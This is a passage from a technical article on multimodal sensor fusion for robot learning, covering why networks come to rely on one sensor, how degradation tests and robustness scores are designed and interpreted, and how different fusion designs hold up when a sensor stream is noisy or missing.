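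These estimates are rough, so the ranking of the parts is more credible than their exact sizes. CVX finds almost no unique information in the image, which Liang and colleagues attribute to information lost in the clustering. They have some reason to trust BATCH more, because the image is also the best single predictor in this task. But on artificial data with a known answer, BATCH recovered only about half of the redundant or unique information.

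If the BATCH figures are roughly right, vision's dominance in this task is mostly justified. Without the image, the time series could supply only 0.78 bits, about 29% of the total, so any model would lose a lot of accuracy. Nearly all of those 0.78 bits are redundant with the image. They would help if the image failed, but a network that already uses the image gains little when training on clean data by also learning to extract them from contact forces.

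Liang and colleagues also decomposed the predictions of trained models, because what a model learns can differ from what its data contain. Models that drew more unique information from a modality tended to lose more performance when it was missing (a correlation of 0.8). Some models lost a lot even though they drew little unique information from the missing modality. Their losses tended to rise with synergy, since information that comes from combining two inputs is lost when either is missing.

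### The network learns one sensor faster

Differences in how much information each sensor carries can't fully explain why one dominates. Wang, Tran and Feiszli (2019), in *What Makes Training Multi-modal Classification Networks Hard?*, found that the best video classifier with one kind of input often beat the classifier that had several, even though the extra inputs should have helped or at least done no harm. They attributed this to overfitting, which means learning details of the training examples that don't carry over to new ones. Networks with several inputs overfit more easily because they are larger. Each kind of input also overfits and generalises at a different rate, so a single training schedule can't suit them all.

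In *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning in Multi-modal Deep Neural Networks* (2022), Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues hypothesised more specifically that a network comes to rely on the modality it learns from fastest, and then stops learning to use the rest. They tested networks with one branch per modality and links that carry information between the branches. To measure how much a branch depended on the other modality, they replaced the information arriving through the links with its average over the training data. In a network that recognised hand gestures from colour and depth video, the colour branch lost 63% of its accuracy without information from depth, while the depth branch lost 1% without information from colour.

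Wu and colleagues then gave networks two identical copies of the same input. The imbalance favoured either copy about equally often and averaged zero, whereas with different modalities it had favoured the same one on average. Because both copies held the same information, the imbalance in each network must have come from the random starting weights and the course of training.

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Modality Competition*, proved that chance can have this effect in a simplified classifier. Each modality has a one-layer encoder, and the network adds up the class scores from the two encoders. Let Γ measure how well an encoder matches the pattern that identifies a class. Early in training it grows according to

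change in Γ ∝ Γ^(q − 1), where q is at least 3

An encoder with a small lead therefore grows faster and extends its lead. If q is 3, the signals are equally strong, and two encoders start at 0.012 and 0.010, the second is only at about 0.057 when the first reaches 1. The first encoder then reduces the training error, which leaves little error for the second to learn from.

A network is more likely to rely on the modality with the stronger signal, but Huang and colleagues show that it has some chance of relying on a much weaker one instead. This is also determined separately for each class, so a network can neglect the camera for some objects and touch for others. The researchers found signs of this in an experiment that classified items from images and text. For classes such as "fabric", the jointly trained image encoder scored zero, although a network trained on images alone scored above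 zero.

In this theory, the joint network's test error is about p₁μ₁ + p₂μ₂, where μ is the share of cases in which a modality doesn't carry enough information and p is the average probability that the modality wins a class. If the better modality has a μ of 1% and a p of 0.8, and the other has a μ of 5% and a p of 0.2, the joint network errs in 1.8% of cases, compared with 1% for a network that uses only the better modality.

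#### Learned first, but not most useful

*Balancing Multi-modal Sensor Learning via Multi-objective Optimization* (Fernando, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) also explains why the modality a network learns first need not be the most useful one. It analyses a two-layer linear network with feature concatenation, which the paper calls late fusion. Each modality's contribution is the product of its encoder weights and its output weights, which all start near zero. Each layer's gradient contains the other layer's weights as a factor, so learning starts slowly and then accelerates.

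Adding a second layer to the example with v = 3x and t = x makes v even more dominant. Suppose each sensor has one encoder weight and one output weight, and all four start at 0.01. Relative to their size, the weights for v now grow three times as fast as the weights for t, so they have grown eightfold by the time the weights for t have doubled. When the error reaches zero, v supplies 99.85% of the answer and t supplies only 0.15%, compared with 10% in the single-layer model.

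How fast a network learns from an input early in training depends on the input's covariance with the target, which changes with the input's scale. Suppose the target is the sum of two independent parts with variances of 1 and 4. Sensor A reports six times the first part, and sensor B reports the second part unscaled. The covariance with the target is 6 for A and 4 for B, so the network learns from A first, although A accounts for only a fifth of the target's variance and B accounts for the rest. Fernando and colleagues call this "superficial modality preference", a term from a 2023 theory by Zhang, Latham and Saxe.

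In this last example, the network still learns B later because A leaves an error that only B can remove. The neglect can become permanent if the sensors share their information, as v and t do, if the network removes the remaining training error by memorising examples, or if training stops too early.

Fernando and colleagues compared each modality's accuracy when trained alone with its accuracy inside a jointly trained model. CREMA-D is a set of recordings that a model has to classify into six emotions, and UR-Funny is a humour-detection task with two possible answers.

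| Dataset and modality | Trained alone | Within the joint model | Joint model with all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CREMA-D, audio | 59.31% | 58.02% | 60.26% |
| CREMA-D, video | 61.04% | 22.69% | 60.26% |
| UR-Funny, text | 63.74% | 62.49% | 63.10% |
| UR-Funny, audio | 58.00% | 53.02% | 63.10% |
| UR-Funny, video | 53.12% | 50.18% | 63.10% |

On CREMA-D, a model trained on video alone was slightly more accurate than one trained on audio alone, but video's accuracy within the joint model was not far above the 17% expected from guessing among six emotions. The joint model relied too much on audio, since video was at least as informative. On UR-Funny, the dominant modality, text, was also the most informative, so the model's reliance on it was largely justified.

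*G2D* (Rakib and Bagavathi, 2025) reports the same reversal on CREMA-D. Its audio-only network also gave the correct emotion a higher average probability than its video-only network did. The modality that leads in training may therefore be the one that produces confident answers, even if it is no more accurate on new data.

To correct the imbalance, Fernando and colleagues treat training as a problem with several objectives. They measure how far each modality's loss, f₁ or f₂, is above the lowest value it could reach alone, f₁* or f₂*, and penalise the larger gap:

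total loss = fused loss + λ · max(f₁ − f₁*, f₂ − f₂*)

On CREMA-D, this raised the joint model's accuracy from 60.26% to 75.96% and its video part's accuracy from 22.69% to 59.76%. Ordinary training had left usable visual information unused. But these benchmarks consist of audio, video and text, so they are weak evidence of how large the effect is in robots.

### The useful signal is rare

Touch often matters only briefly, as in Chen and colleagues' example of the opaque container. Suppose the touch reading is zero for 90% of the time steps and informative for the other 10%. The training loss averages over all steps, and at each step the gradient for the touch weight is multiplied by the touch reading. Nine steps out of ten therefore add nothing to that gradient, and the network learns from touch a tenth as fast as it would if the same signal were always present.

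If only touch carries the information, its weight may still reach the right value after longer training. But many training methods also penalise large weights at every step to prevent overfitting. In a one-weight model whose correct weight is 1, adding a penalty of ½λb² to the loss makes the touch weight b settle at 0.1/(0.1 + λ). With a deliberately large λ of 0.1, the touch weight is 0.5, while a signal that was always present would get a weight of 0.91.

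Wu and colleagues saw a related effect in networks trained to recognise objects from a front and a rear view. Stronger weight penalties were associated with a larger imbalance between the views. Their experiment did not involve touch or rare signals, so the argument that rarity is a cause rests mainly on the arithmetic.

The neglect is also hard to notice because contacts are rare. A policy that predicts every movement through free space correctly and gets every contact wrong is right on 90% of the steps, even if it never completes the task.

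### The demonstrations are too uniform

Robots often learn from a small number of demonstrations by one person in one room. Suppose the demonstrator always starts the arm in the same pose and puts the object in nearly the same place. The arm's joint readings then predict when to close the gripper as well as the camera image does, and they are much easier to learn from. The network can learn to close the gripper at a certain arm position and ignore the camera, which works until somebody moves the object.

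Small datasets also produce such correlations by chance. If two quantities are unrelated, their correlation in a sample of n independent demonstrations has a standard deviation of about 1/√(n − 1), which is 0.33 for 10 demonstrations and 0.03 for 1,000. Recording more frames per demonstration helps little, because frames from the same demonstration share the same room, lighting and object position.

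Wu and colleagues show how damaging a misleading correlation can be, though with handwritten digits, not robots. Each example paired a grey image with a coloured one. Colour was a strong clue to the digit in the 60,000 training examples but not in the evaluation data. A network that used only the grey images reached 99.14% accuracy, while one that used both reached 45.26%. The result shows that a large dataset offers no protection if every example contains the same coincidence. The experiment doesn't measure how common such correlations are in robot data, because the researchers planted this one on purpose.

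### Is dominance harmless if it is efficient?

One can defend a dominant sensor as efficient. If two sensors provide the same information, a network that uses only one of them loses nothing on clean data. A network that relies more on one sensor can still gain from fusion. In the gesture task, Wu and colleagues' fused networks reached 79.81% when trained from scratch, compared with 77.59% for the best single-input network. In the example with error sizes of 0.5 and 1, the best choice is to give the better sensor 80% of the weight.

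But that choice is best only while the sensors' relative quality stays the same. In the table below, the weights stay at 0.8 and 0.2 as the leading sensor gets worse and the other sensor's typical error remains 1.

| Typical error of the leading sensor | Fused error, fixed weights | Fused error, best weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (as in training) | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 1.61 | 0.89 |
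| 4 | 3.21 | 0.97 |

Once the leading sensor's error exceeds about 1.22, the fused estimate is worse than the weaker sensor alone. But if both sensors get worse by the same factor, the weights of 0.8 and 0.2 remain the best. Fog that affects a camera but not a radar is therefore a bigger problem for fixed weights than a general loss of quality.

The relative quality of sensors also changes in normal operation. Gong and colleagues point out that dominance varies between samples, between tasks and during training. In one of their experiments, they trained the video part of a model to imitate the dominant audio part. Some samples that only the video part had originally classified correctly were then misclassified. In the bag task, the better sensor changes from vision to touch during every attempt.

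The harm from dominance also depends on how much information the other sensors carry about the task. If they carry none, dominance does no harm, and the robot can only stop when its main sensor fails. By the BATCH estimate for MuJoCo Push, a model that ignored the time series would lose only 0.11 of 2.65 bits while the camera works. If the camera fails, the same model would lose all 0.78 bits that the time series could still have provided.

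## How is a degradation test run, and what can its score prove?

A model that neglects one of its sensors can still score well on clean data, so researchers have to damage the inputs to measure how much the model depends on each sensor. A *degradation test* runs a finished model on inputs with a known fault and compares its results with those on clean inputs. The choices researchers make in running the test can change which model looks robust and which sensor looks dominant.

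### The procedure

In MultiBench, Liang and colleagues train each model on clean data, add faults only to the test data, and raise the severity from 0 (no noise) to 1 (complete noise). For a robot with a camera and touch pads, a full test along these lines has seven steps:

1. Train the fused model and a unimodal baseline for each sensor on the same clean data, then leave them unchanged.
2. Score every model on clean test data.
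3. Choose the fault (noisy, faded or off), the modality to damage, the severity and, if the content disappears, the value that replaces it.
4. Apply the fault to that modality and hold the other streams fixed.
5. Score the fused model again on the same test cases, and repeat at higher severities.
6. Do the same for every other modality, and then for combinations of modalities.
7. Compare each result with the clean score and with a baseline trained only on the sensors that still work.

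Holding the other streams fixed lets a tester attribute a drop in the score to one sensor. Testing combinations also matters because redundant sensors can compensate for each other. If two cameras show the same object, covering either one may not lower the score, while covering both makes the robot fail the task. Damaging only one camera at a time would then make both seem unimportant.

MultiBench runs one series of tests for each modality and, where the data allow it, one more in which all modalities degrade together, for example by dropping out for several time steps in a row. For a robot with four sensors, these series cover at most five of the 15 possible sets of failed sensors.

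Yang, Romeres and colleagues (2026), in *Sensing Which Modality Matters*, choose combinations according to what each camera can see. In their simulated tasks, they label a camera useless for a stretch of the task if the object the robot must handle is out of its view in at least 75% of the frames. They then black out part of the useless camera's image, which should not affect a good policy. In another condition, they damage every camera except one useful one to test whether the policy can continue with a single informative view.

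The baseline in step 7 shows how much of a drop was avoidable. Suppose a fused model's score falls from 0.90 to 0.30 without its camera. If the touch-only baseline scores 0.35, hardly any of the drop was avoidable, but if it scores 0.70, much of it was.

### From many results to one score

*Retained performance* is the score under a fault divided by the same model's clean score. If M(s) is the score at severity s, then

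R(s) = M(s) / M(0)

Alam (2026), in *Robust Cross-Modal Foundation Model Perception for Underwater Robots under Degraded Visual Conditions*, averages this ratio over four severities:

mean retained performance = [R(1) + R(2) + R(3) + R(4)] / 4

Alam warns that this average measures how much of its performance a model keeps, not how accurate it is. A value slightly above 1 means performance stayed about the same, and isn't evidence that the fault helped.

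For example, suppose a fault lowers model A's score from 0.90 to 0.60 and model B's from 0.70 to 0.63. A retains 67% of its score and B retains 90%. This makes B look far more robust, although it scores only 0.03 higher than A under the fault and 0.20 lower without it. If the fault is present a fraction q of the time, A averages 0.90 − 0.30q and B averages 0.70 − 0.07q, so A is better overall unless the fault is present more than about 87% of the time.

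Retained performance also doesn't account for what a model could score by guessing. A model choosing between two equally common classes scores 0.5 by chance. If its clean score is 0.6 and a fault removes everything it can use, its score falls to 0.5, so it still retains 83%. Subtracting 0.5 from both scores first gives 0%, which describes the loss better. This matters less for most robot tasks, where random movements almost never succeed.

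An average over sensors can hide a complete failure. A model that scores 0.20, 0.88 and 0.88 when it loses each of its three sensors in turn averages 0.65, the same as a model that scores 0.65 whichever sensor it loses. The first model is useless without its first sensor, so a report should give the score for each loss, or at least the worst one.

The *area under the performance curve* uses the scores themselves instead of ratios. The tester plots the score against severity from 0 to 1 and measures the area below the line, which equals the average score over that range. This avoids rewarding a low clean score, but it can still hide a collapse. If straight lines connect the points, scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 at severities of 0, 0.5 and 1 give an area of 0.70, the same as scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5.

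MultiBench measures areas relative to a baseline b, which is a feature-concatenation model. For a model f,

relative robustness = ∫ [M_f(σ) − M_b(σ)] dσ

effective robustness = ∫ [M_f(σ) − M_b(σ) − (M_f(0) − M_b(0))] dσ

Here σ is the severity, and both integrals run from 0 to 1. Relative robustness is positive if the model scores higher than the baseline on average. Effective robustness is calculated after shifting the baseline's curve so that both models start from the same clean score. It therefore measures whether the model loses less than the baseline.

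Liang and colleagues illustrate the difference between relative and effective robustness with one model whose score falls from 0.80 to 0.75 and another whose score falls from 0.90 to 0.76. If the first model is the baseline and both scores fall linearly, the second model's relative robustness is +0.055 and its effective robustness is −0.045. The second model scores higher at every severity, but its lead shrinks from 0.10 to 0.01 as the noise grows.

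The shift can be unfair to accurate models. Suppose complete noise in all modalities reduces every two-class model's accuracy to 0.5. A baseline that starts at 0.8 loses 0.3, so when its curve is shifted up to match a model that starts at 0.9, the curve ends at 0.6. The more accurate model ends at 0.5, and the calculation counts the 0.1 difference against it, even though no model can reach 0.6 on pure noise.

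### Finding the dominant modality

Researchers use several methods to find out which sensor a model relies on, and the methods can give different answers for the same model.

| Method | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | Change in score or task success when a modality's content disappears | Depends on the replacement value, and misses redundant sensors unless the test includes combinations |
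| Graded perturbation | How fast the score falls as a fault gets worse | Needs comparable severities for different sensors |
| Change in action | How far the model's output moves on recorded inputs | Ignores what the changed action leads to |
| Attention share | How much of a transformer's attention goes to a modality | A model can attend to data that hardly affect its output |
| Gate weight | How much weight a gate gives to a modality | The weighted features or predictions may carry little information |

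Removal, graded perturbation and change in action are interventions, because the tester changes the input and observes the effect. Attention shares and gate weights are internal numbers that the tester reads while the model processes ordinary inputs, so they don't measure causal effect. For example, a gate might always give a camera's expert 90% of the weight even though that expert outputs 2 newtons whatever the image shows. Covering the camera would then not change the model's output. Alam likewise treats gate weights as learned coefficients, not as calibrated probabilities that a sensor is reliable.

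Different interventions can also give different results, because a model may handle one fault but not another. In the sparse version of the grip example, switching the camera off leaves the answer at exactly 2, while a falsely high camera reading raises it to 6. A removal test would therefore show no dependence on the camera, while a perturbation test would show strong dependence.

#### Attention and gradients

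A transformer divides its inputs into pieces called *tokens*, and attention weights determine how much information each token takes from the others. *VLA Knows Its Limits* (2026) summarises two reasons to be careful with these weights. Language models attend disproportionately to the first tokens of a text, and vision-language models often attend strongly to conspicuous but irrelevant parts of an image.

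*When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) changed attention directly by penalising attention to images while training four robot policies that follow written instructions. Training continued until language had more than 90% of the attention share in all four. The method worked for two policies, but in the other two the high share did not ensure that the instruction controlled the action. Transformers process both written instructions and sensor data as tokens, so a high attention share for a camera or touch sensor may not ensure that it controls the action either.

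Weighting the attention by the size of the information it passes on gives a better estimate. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) does this for π0.5, a policy that receives images, the robot's state and an instruction. By this measure, the instruction contributed about 26–28% of the total on one simulated benchmark, 2% on another and 10% on a real robot. A simple probe could still read the target object from the network's internal features, so information can be present inside a model and have little effect on what the robot does.

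Gradients offer a cheap approximation to removal. *Making Future-Predictive Representations Actionable* (2026) estimates how much the training loss would change if one token's internal values V became zero:

change in loss ≈ −Σ V × ∂L/∂V

This needs only one pass through the network and a gradient calculation, but it assumes that the slope stays the same all the way to zero. That assumption fails for the mixture of experts in the grip example, whose gate scores are 2v and t. On clean input, the slope of its answer with respect to v is 1.46, so this kind of estimate predicts that losing the camera will lower the answer by 1.46. The actual drop is 0.54, because the gate moves weight to the touch expert as the camera fades.

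#### Actions and outcomes

A change in a robot's next action matters mainly because of its consequences. *IMPACT-VLA* (Kim and Park, 2026) starts with a successful run of a simulated manipulation task and divides it into phases at the points where the arm's motion changes. It then replaces one or more inputs during chosen phases and reruns the task from the same starting state, so early errors affect everything the robot senses later.

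To deal with redundancy, they use the *Shapley value*, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors. If V(S) is the success rate when only the set of inputs S is intact, the value of input b is

value of b = average of [V(S with b) − V(S)]

The average is over all the orders in which the tester could restore the inputs one by one, and S contains the inputs restored before b. If either of two cameras is enough for success, each gets a value of ½. Removing each camera while keeping the other would give both a value of 0.

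Kim and Park tested one policy on 30 tasks. In 25 of them, the dominant modality changed between phases, so a single ranking of modalities for the whole task can be wrong at the moment of the grasp. Their method was also more faithful than the immediate change in action at identifying the information that success depended on. In some runs, the robot succeeded without returning to its original path, so a large change in movement doesn't always mean failure.

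Kim and Park used only one starting state per task, so the rankings may not hold for other starting states. The method also takes many runs. A task with four inputs and three phases has 12 separate pieces to restore, which makes 4,096 combinations. They sample 128 orders of restoring the pieces instead of testing every combination, but that would still take up to 1,664 runs.

The easier test, on recorded data, can support opposite conclusions depending on how the tester interprets it. In navigation tasks, Yang, Romeres and colleagues compared a standard policy with one trained to ignore damage to cameras that showed nothing useful. They measured the squared error between each policy's action and the demonstrated one, with and without that damage.

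| Policy | Clean error | Error under the fault | Increase | Success under the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0616 | 0.0809 | 31% | 15% |
| Trained to ignore the damage | 0.0780 | 0.0903 | 16% | 37% |

The specially trained policy had the larger error under the fault but succeeded more than twice as often. The percentage increase in error correctly predicted the better policy, while the error itself did not. This is weak evidence for preferring the percentage, because the two policies differed in success on only four of the 11 navigation segments. The specially trained policy did better on all four, but the researchers' paired test still gives a p-value of 0.0625, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

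### What replaces the missing data

If a network never saw zeros from a sensor in training, a test that replaces that sensor's data with zeros measures the combined effect of losing information and receiving an unfamiliar input.

Suppose a model predicts grip force as v + t − 5, and the camera feature v always lies between 4 and 6 in training and averages 5. Replacing v with 0 shifts the prediction by about 5 newtons, while replacing it with 5 shifts the prediction by at most 1 newton, which is the most that v's variation around its average ever contributed. A test with zeros would therefore greatly overstate how much information the model uses from the camera.

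The right replacement depends on the purpose of the test. To predict what happens when a cable breaks, the tester should use whatever the sensor's software outputs when that happens, such as zeros or a frozen frame. To measure how much the model uses the sensor's information, an average or a reading from an unrelated run is better. Kim and Park use the average image for their main results, then repeat the analysis with a uniform grey image, heavy blur and random noise to test how much the results depend on that choice. For the robot's own state, they mainly use the average state.

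Replacing a sensor's input with its average can also be unrealistic. The average of many touch maps, for example, may be a faint contact across the whole pad, which no real object would produce. If a sensor looks dominant under several different replacements, the result is less likely to come from one unusual input.

### Making severities comparable

A comparison between sensors is fair only if the faults are similarly severe, and adding noise of the same numerical size to each sensor doesn't ensure that. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 is fairly mild for an image with pixel values between 0 and 1. For a joint angle in radians, 0.1 is an error of almost 6 degrees, and an error that size at the shoulder moves the tip of a one-metre arm by about 10 cm.

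Kim, Kokilepersaud and colleagues (2026), in *Countering Multi-modal Representation Collapse through Rank-targeted Fusion*, calibrated the noise separately for each modality. Their models predict a person's next actions from colour and depth video. They chose noise levels that changed each modality's internal features by a comparable amount:

| Noise level | Standard deviation for depth | Standard deviation for colour |
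|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Large | 0.15 | 0.30 |

The colour value is 3.3 times the depth value at the small level and twice at the large level, so no single conversion factor would have worked. At these levels, a version of the model without the proposed fusion module lost much more accuracy from noisy depth than from noisy colour. The calibration makes it less likely that this difference only reflects harsher noise in the depth data.

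But calibrating by features can partly hide an encoder's sensitivity to noise, which the test should measure, because the tester gives less noise to a sensor whose encoder is more sensitive. Alternatively, the tester can increase the noise on each sensor until its unimodal baseline loses the same share of its score, such as 20%. The fused model's losses then show how it responds to equally harmful faults.

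Neither method shows how likely a fault is in practice. Alam states that the severity levels in the underwater test don't correspond to particular water conditions or visibility distances. Scores at these levels can be used to rank models, but not to predict how well a robot will see in a particular harbour.

### Tests that repeat the training

A model may handle a fault well only because it was trained on that fault. If training and testing both add the same kind of noise, the network can learn to filter that noise and still fail when a camera lens is dirty. Training only on clean data, as in MultiBench, avoids this problem, but researchers who train a model to withstand faults need to test it on faults that were not in its training.

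Yang, Romeres and colleagues tested with different faults from the one they used in training. During training, they covered 30–80% of an image with two to five randomly placed rectangles of noise. In the simulated tests, they covered 30–70% with one to three black rectangles near the centre. On real robots, they also put unfamiliar objects in front of the cameras. The black rectangles still resemble the training fault, since both cover parts of the image. The objects are a harder test because they also add misleading content.

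### How many trials are enough?

Tests on real robots are slow, so researchers often run only 10 to 30 trials per condition. If the true success rate is p, the chance of five successes in a row is p⁵, which is 5% when p is about 0.55. Five successes in five trials therefore support only a success rate above about 55%, with one-sided 95% confidence.

After n trials without a failure, the highest failure rate that remains plausible at the same level is

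1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

If a robot completes 30 trials without a failure, we can conclude with one-sided 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 10%. Supporting a failure rate below 1% takes 299 trials without a failure. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, uses the stricter two-sided 95% interval, under which 20 successes in 20 trials support a success rate of at least 83.2%.

When some trials fail, the *Wilson interval* is a common choice. If p̂ is the observed success rate and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, its ends are

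[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

*LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) lists the intervals for ten trials, and *Noise-Invariant Spatial Encoding for 3D Manipulation Policies under Depth Corruption* (2026) gives them for real-robot tasks with 30 trials each.

| Successes | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 50% | 24% to 76% |
| 6 of 10 | 60% | 31% to 83% |
| 9 of 10 | 90% | 60% to 98% |
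| 20 of 30 | 67% | 49% to 81% |
| 25 of 30 | 83% | 66% to 93% |

Retained performance is even less certain, because it divides one uncertain number by another. If a robot succeeds in 9 of 10 clean trials and 6 of 10 with a fault, it retains 67%. Dividing opposite ends of the two intervals gives a range of 32% to 138%. This range somewhat exaggerates the uncertainty, but the difference between 9 and 6 successes is also not significant under Fisher's exact test (p = 0.30).

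Comparing two policies takes many trials. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) compares a policy that succeeded in 15 of 18 trials (83%) with one that succeeded in 11 of 17 (65%). Its analysis still gives an 11% probability that the second policy is better. *Physical AI* estimates that reliably distinguishing true success rates of 60% and 70% takes about 356 independent trials per policy.

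A difference that isn't significant also doesn't show that two policies are equal. In a test by Yang, Romeres and colleagues on a robot with touch sensors, their specially trained policy succeeded in 14 of 20 trials with unfamiliar objects in view, and the standard policy in 11 of 20 (p = 0.51). The researchers call the result "underpowered rather than absent" because the training clearly helped on another robot. But that robot had two arms and no touch sensors, so its result is weak evidence of whether the training helps here, or by how much.

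These calculations assume independent trials. *CORE-RL* (2026), which estimates failure rates in simulation, draws a new starting state and new noise for every run to meet this condition. Trials on real robots may share an operator, a setup or a slowly drifting sensor, in which case 40 trials provide less information than 40 independent ones.

Variation between tasks adds uncertainty. The standard policy of Yang, Romeres and colleagues succeeded in 12 of 40 trials with unfamiliar objects on the two-armed robot. If these were 40 independent trials with one common success rate, the standard error would be about 7 percentage points. But the trials came from only four tasks, and the standard error based on the four task averages is 15 points. The larger figure is the better guide to how the policy would do on a new task.

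A complete test can take too many runs to be practical on a real robot. If each of three sensors is tested at four levels of noise, at four levels of fading and switched off, there are 27 faulty conditions and one clean one. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey, estimates that a margin of error of about 10 percentage points takes 100 real runs per condition, which makes 2,800 runs. It suggests a small first round to rank the faults, followed by enough trials to measure the important ones. The first round can't establish that any particular fault does harm, because even if none of the 27 had any effect, comparing each with the clean condition at the 5% level would produce more than one false alarm on average.

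## Which kinds of fusion lose least when a stream is noisy or absent?

Controlled comparisons support late fusion's reputation for inherent robustness less than they might seem to. The reputation rests on each sensor having its own predictor, so that a fault in one can't disturb the others. In a large benchmark that includes robot data, "late fusion" does hold up well, but the model given that name combines features, not predictions. A newer benchmark on medical and wearable sensors shows clear differences between designs, though their ranking depends on the data and on whether one measures the drop in score or the score that remains.

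### Robot data in MultiBench

MultiBench, by Liang and colleagues, includes two robot datasets. MuJoCo Push is the simulated task of estimating a puck's position. Vision&Touch comes from a real arm trying to insert a triangular peg into a triangular hole. It contains 150 recordings of 1,000 steps each, some with random movements and some with a simple insertion routine. The inputs are colour and depth images from a fixed camera, forces and torques measured just above the peg, the position and velocity of the arm's tip, and the commanded movement. A model has to use these to predict whether the peg will be in contact at the next step and where the tip will be.

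The clean results show how much each sensor contributes. Errors are mean squared errors, and those for the tip are in units of 0.0001.

| Model | Contact (accuracy) | Tip position (error) | Puck position (error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images only | 83.6% | 1.99 | 0.334 |
| Force only | 93.6% | 87.2 | 4.266 |
| Arm position only | 85.6% | 0.202 | 3.885 |
| Feature concatenation ("late fusion") | 93.6% | 0.185 | 0.290 |
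| Sensor Fusion | 93.4% | 0.258 | not tested |
| Low-rank fusion | 93.3% | 0.232 | not tested |
| Full tensor fusion | not tested | not tested | 0.574 |
| Multimodal transformer | not tested | not tested | 0.402 |

The group that created the peg data originally proposed Sensor Fusion. Neither dataset includes a mixture of experts, and low-rank and full tensor fusion are never tested on the same task.

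In every task, one sensor does very well alone. The force sensor measures contact almost directly. The arm's own readings nearly determine the tip's next position, which is close to its current position plus its velocity times the time step. Fusion therefore had little to add on clean data. For contact, no fused model beat force alone. For the other two tasks, feature concatenation was the only fused model in the table to beat the best single sensor.

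#### Adding noise

Liang and colleagues then added noise to the test data only. They corrupted images with random pixel errors, colour changes, crops and rotations. They added Gaussian noise to the force and position readings and deleted single time steps or several in a row. These sensors record faster than a camera, so the noise and gaps also came at a higher frequency.

MultiBench plots its results under noise as curves, so the ranking of the methods is clearer than the exact size of the gaps. On both Vision&Touch and MuJoCo Push, the fused models were much more robust than the single-sensor models. On Vision&Touch, feature concatenation and Sensor Fusion seemed the most robust, while low-rank fusion still did well compared with single sensors. On MuJoCo Push, the error of full tensor fusion grew so much faster than that of the other methods that the plot needed a logarithmic scale.

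This evidence favours concatenation, but it does not cover late fusion, which combines finished predictions, because none of the fused models in the robot tests works that way. Concatenation followed by a shared network is mid fusion, in which a fault can in principle disturb the use of healthy features. It still did well, so this was not a severe weakness on these tasks.

Beating a single-sensor model under noise is also an easy test, because that model has no other input. A fairer baseline is a model trained on the sensors that still work. On the contact task, the position-only model scores 85.6%, so a fused model with a failed force sensor should score at least that.

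#### How fair was the comparison?

Liang and colleagues kept the encoders and the basic training procedure the same and repeated each experiment ten times. On Vision&Touch, the three main fused models had about the same number of parameters (1.09 to 1.20 million), so size can't explain the differences between them, although training length might. They trained concatenation for 15 passes through the data, low-rank fusion for 35 and Sensor Fusion for 50. Vision&Touch has no separate test set, so the clean scores come from the validation data they used to choose settings, which probably makes the scores slightly optimistic.

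The models compared on MuJoCo Push were less evenly matched. Full tensor fusion had 23.5 million parameters, while concatenation had 1.9 million. Even before noise was added, the tensor model had the highest error of the fused models, twice that of concatenation. Its collapse under noise could come from multiplying features, overfitting with too many parameters, or both.

#### What would an ensemble of single-sensor models do?

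An ensemble of separately trained networks, one per sensor, is the simplest real late fusion. The single-sensor results give a rough idea of how one would perform on MuJoCo Push, where a fourth model that saw only the commanded movements had an error of 3.804. If the errors of the four models were independent and averaged zero, a plain average of their predictions would have an error of

(0.334 + 4.266 + 3.885 + 3.804) / 16 ≈ 0.77

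This is more than twice the error of the images alone. Weighting each model by the inverse of its error would reduce the error to about 0.27, slightly better than concatenation. But the image model would then have 80% of the weight, so an undetected camera fault would do nearly as much damage as in a network that relies on images. Both estimates are probably too low because they assume independent errors, which is unlikely when the three weaker models all lack a view of the puck.

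Detecting the fault and dropping the image model would help only a little, because each remaining model has at least 11 times the image model's error. The same fix would work well on the contact task, where the position-only model is just 8 percentage points worse than the force-only one. How much protection late fusion offers could therefore vary widely between robot tasks.

### What multiplication does to noise

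There is a general reason to expect trouble from designs that multiply features. Suppose the correct output is the product of two sensor readings, v and t, which are independent, each with mean 2 and variance 1. One model computes v·t, and another uses the best linear approximation, 2v + 2t − 4. On clean data, the product model has no error, while the linear model has a mean squared error of 1.

Now let independent errors e and f affect the two readings. The product model outputs

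(v + e)(t + f) = vt + vf + te + ef

The last term is the product of the two errors, and the linear model has no such term. If each error has variance s, the mean squared error is 10s + s² for the product model and 8s + 1 for the linear one.

| Variance of each sensor's noise | Error of product model | Error of linear model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 11 | 9 |
| 4 | 56 | 33 |
| 9 | 171 | 73 |

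The linear model does better once the noise variance exceeds about 0.41. If only one sensor is noisy, the s² term disappears and the gap is much smaller. Products of three or four features make simultaneous noise even more harmful because they can multiply three or four errors together. This may partly explain why tensor fusion's error grew so fast on MuJoCo Push.

Michaels, Zhang and Fiterau found the same trade-off in *Encoding Domain Insights into Multi-modal Fusion*, which compares several fusion methods, including their own "Product Fusion", on small real and synthetic tasks. Designing the fusion step around what was already known about the task raised accuracy on clean data when training examples were few, but made the models significantly less robust to noisy inputs.

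This trade-off is a problem for robotics, where demonstrations are expensive and designs that need fewer of them are attractive. An engineer who knows that two readings multiply, such as force and speed when computing mechanical power, has a good reason to build that multiplication into the network. The network will then do better on clean tests, and its weakness will show only in noisy ones. But the experiments were small, so they are better evidence that the trade-off exists than of how large it would be in a robot.

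Low-rank fusion also multiplies features, but it remained fairly robust on Vision&Touch, so multiplication doesn't always lead to collapse. Its smaller size, the appended constants that keep each modality's separate contribution, and the different task could all have helped, but the available comparisons can't separate their effects.

### Mixtures of experts on body sensors

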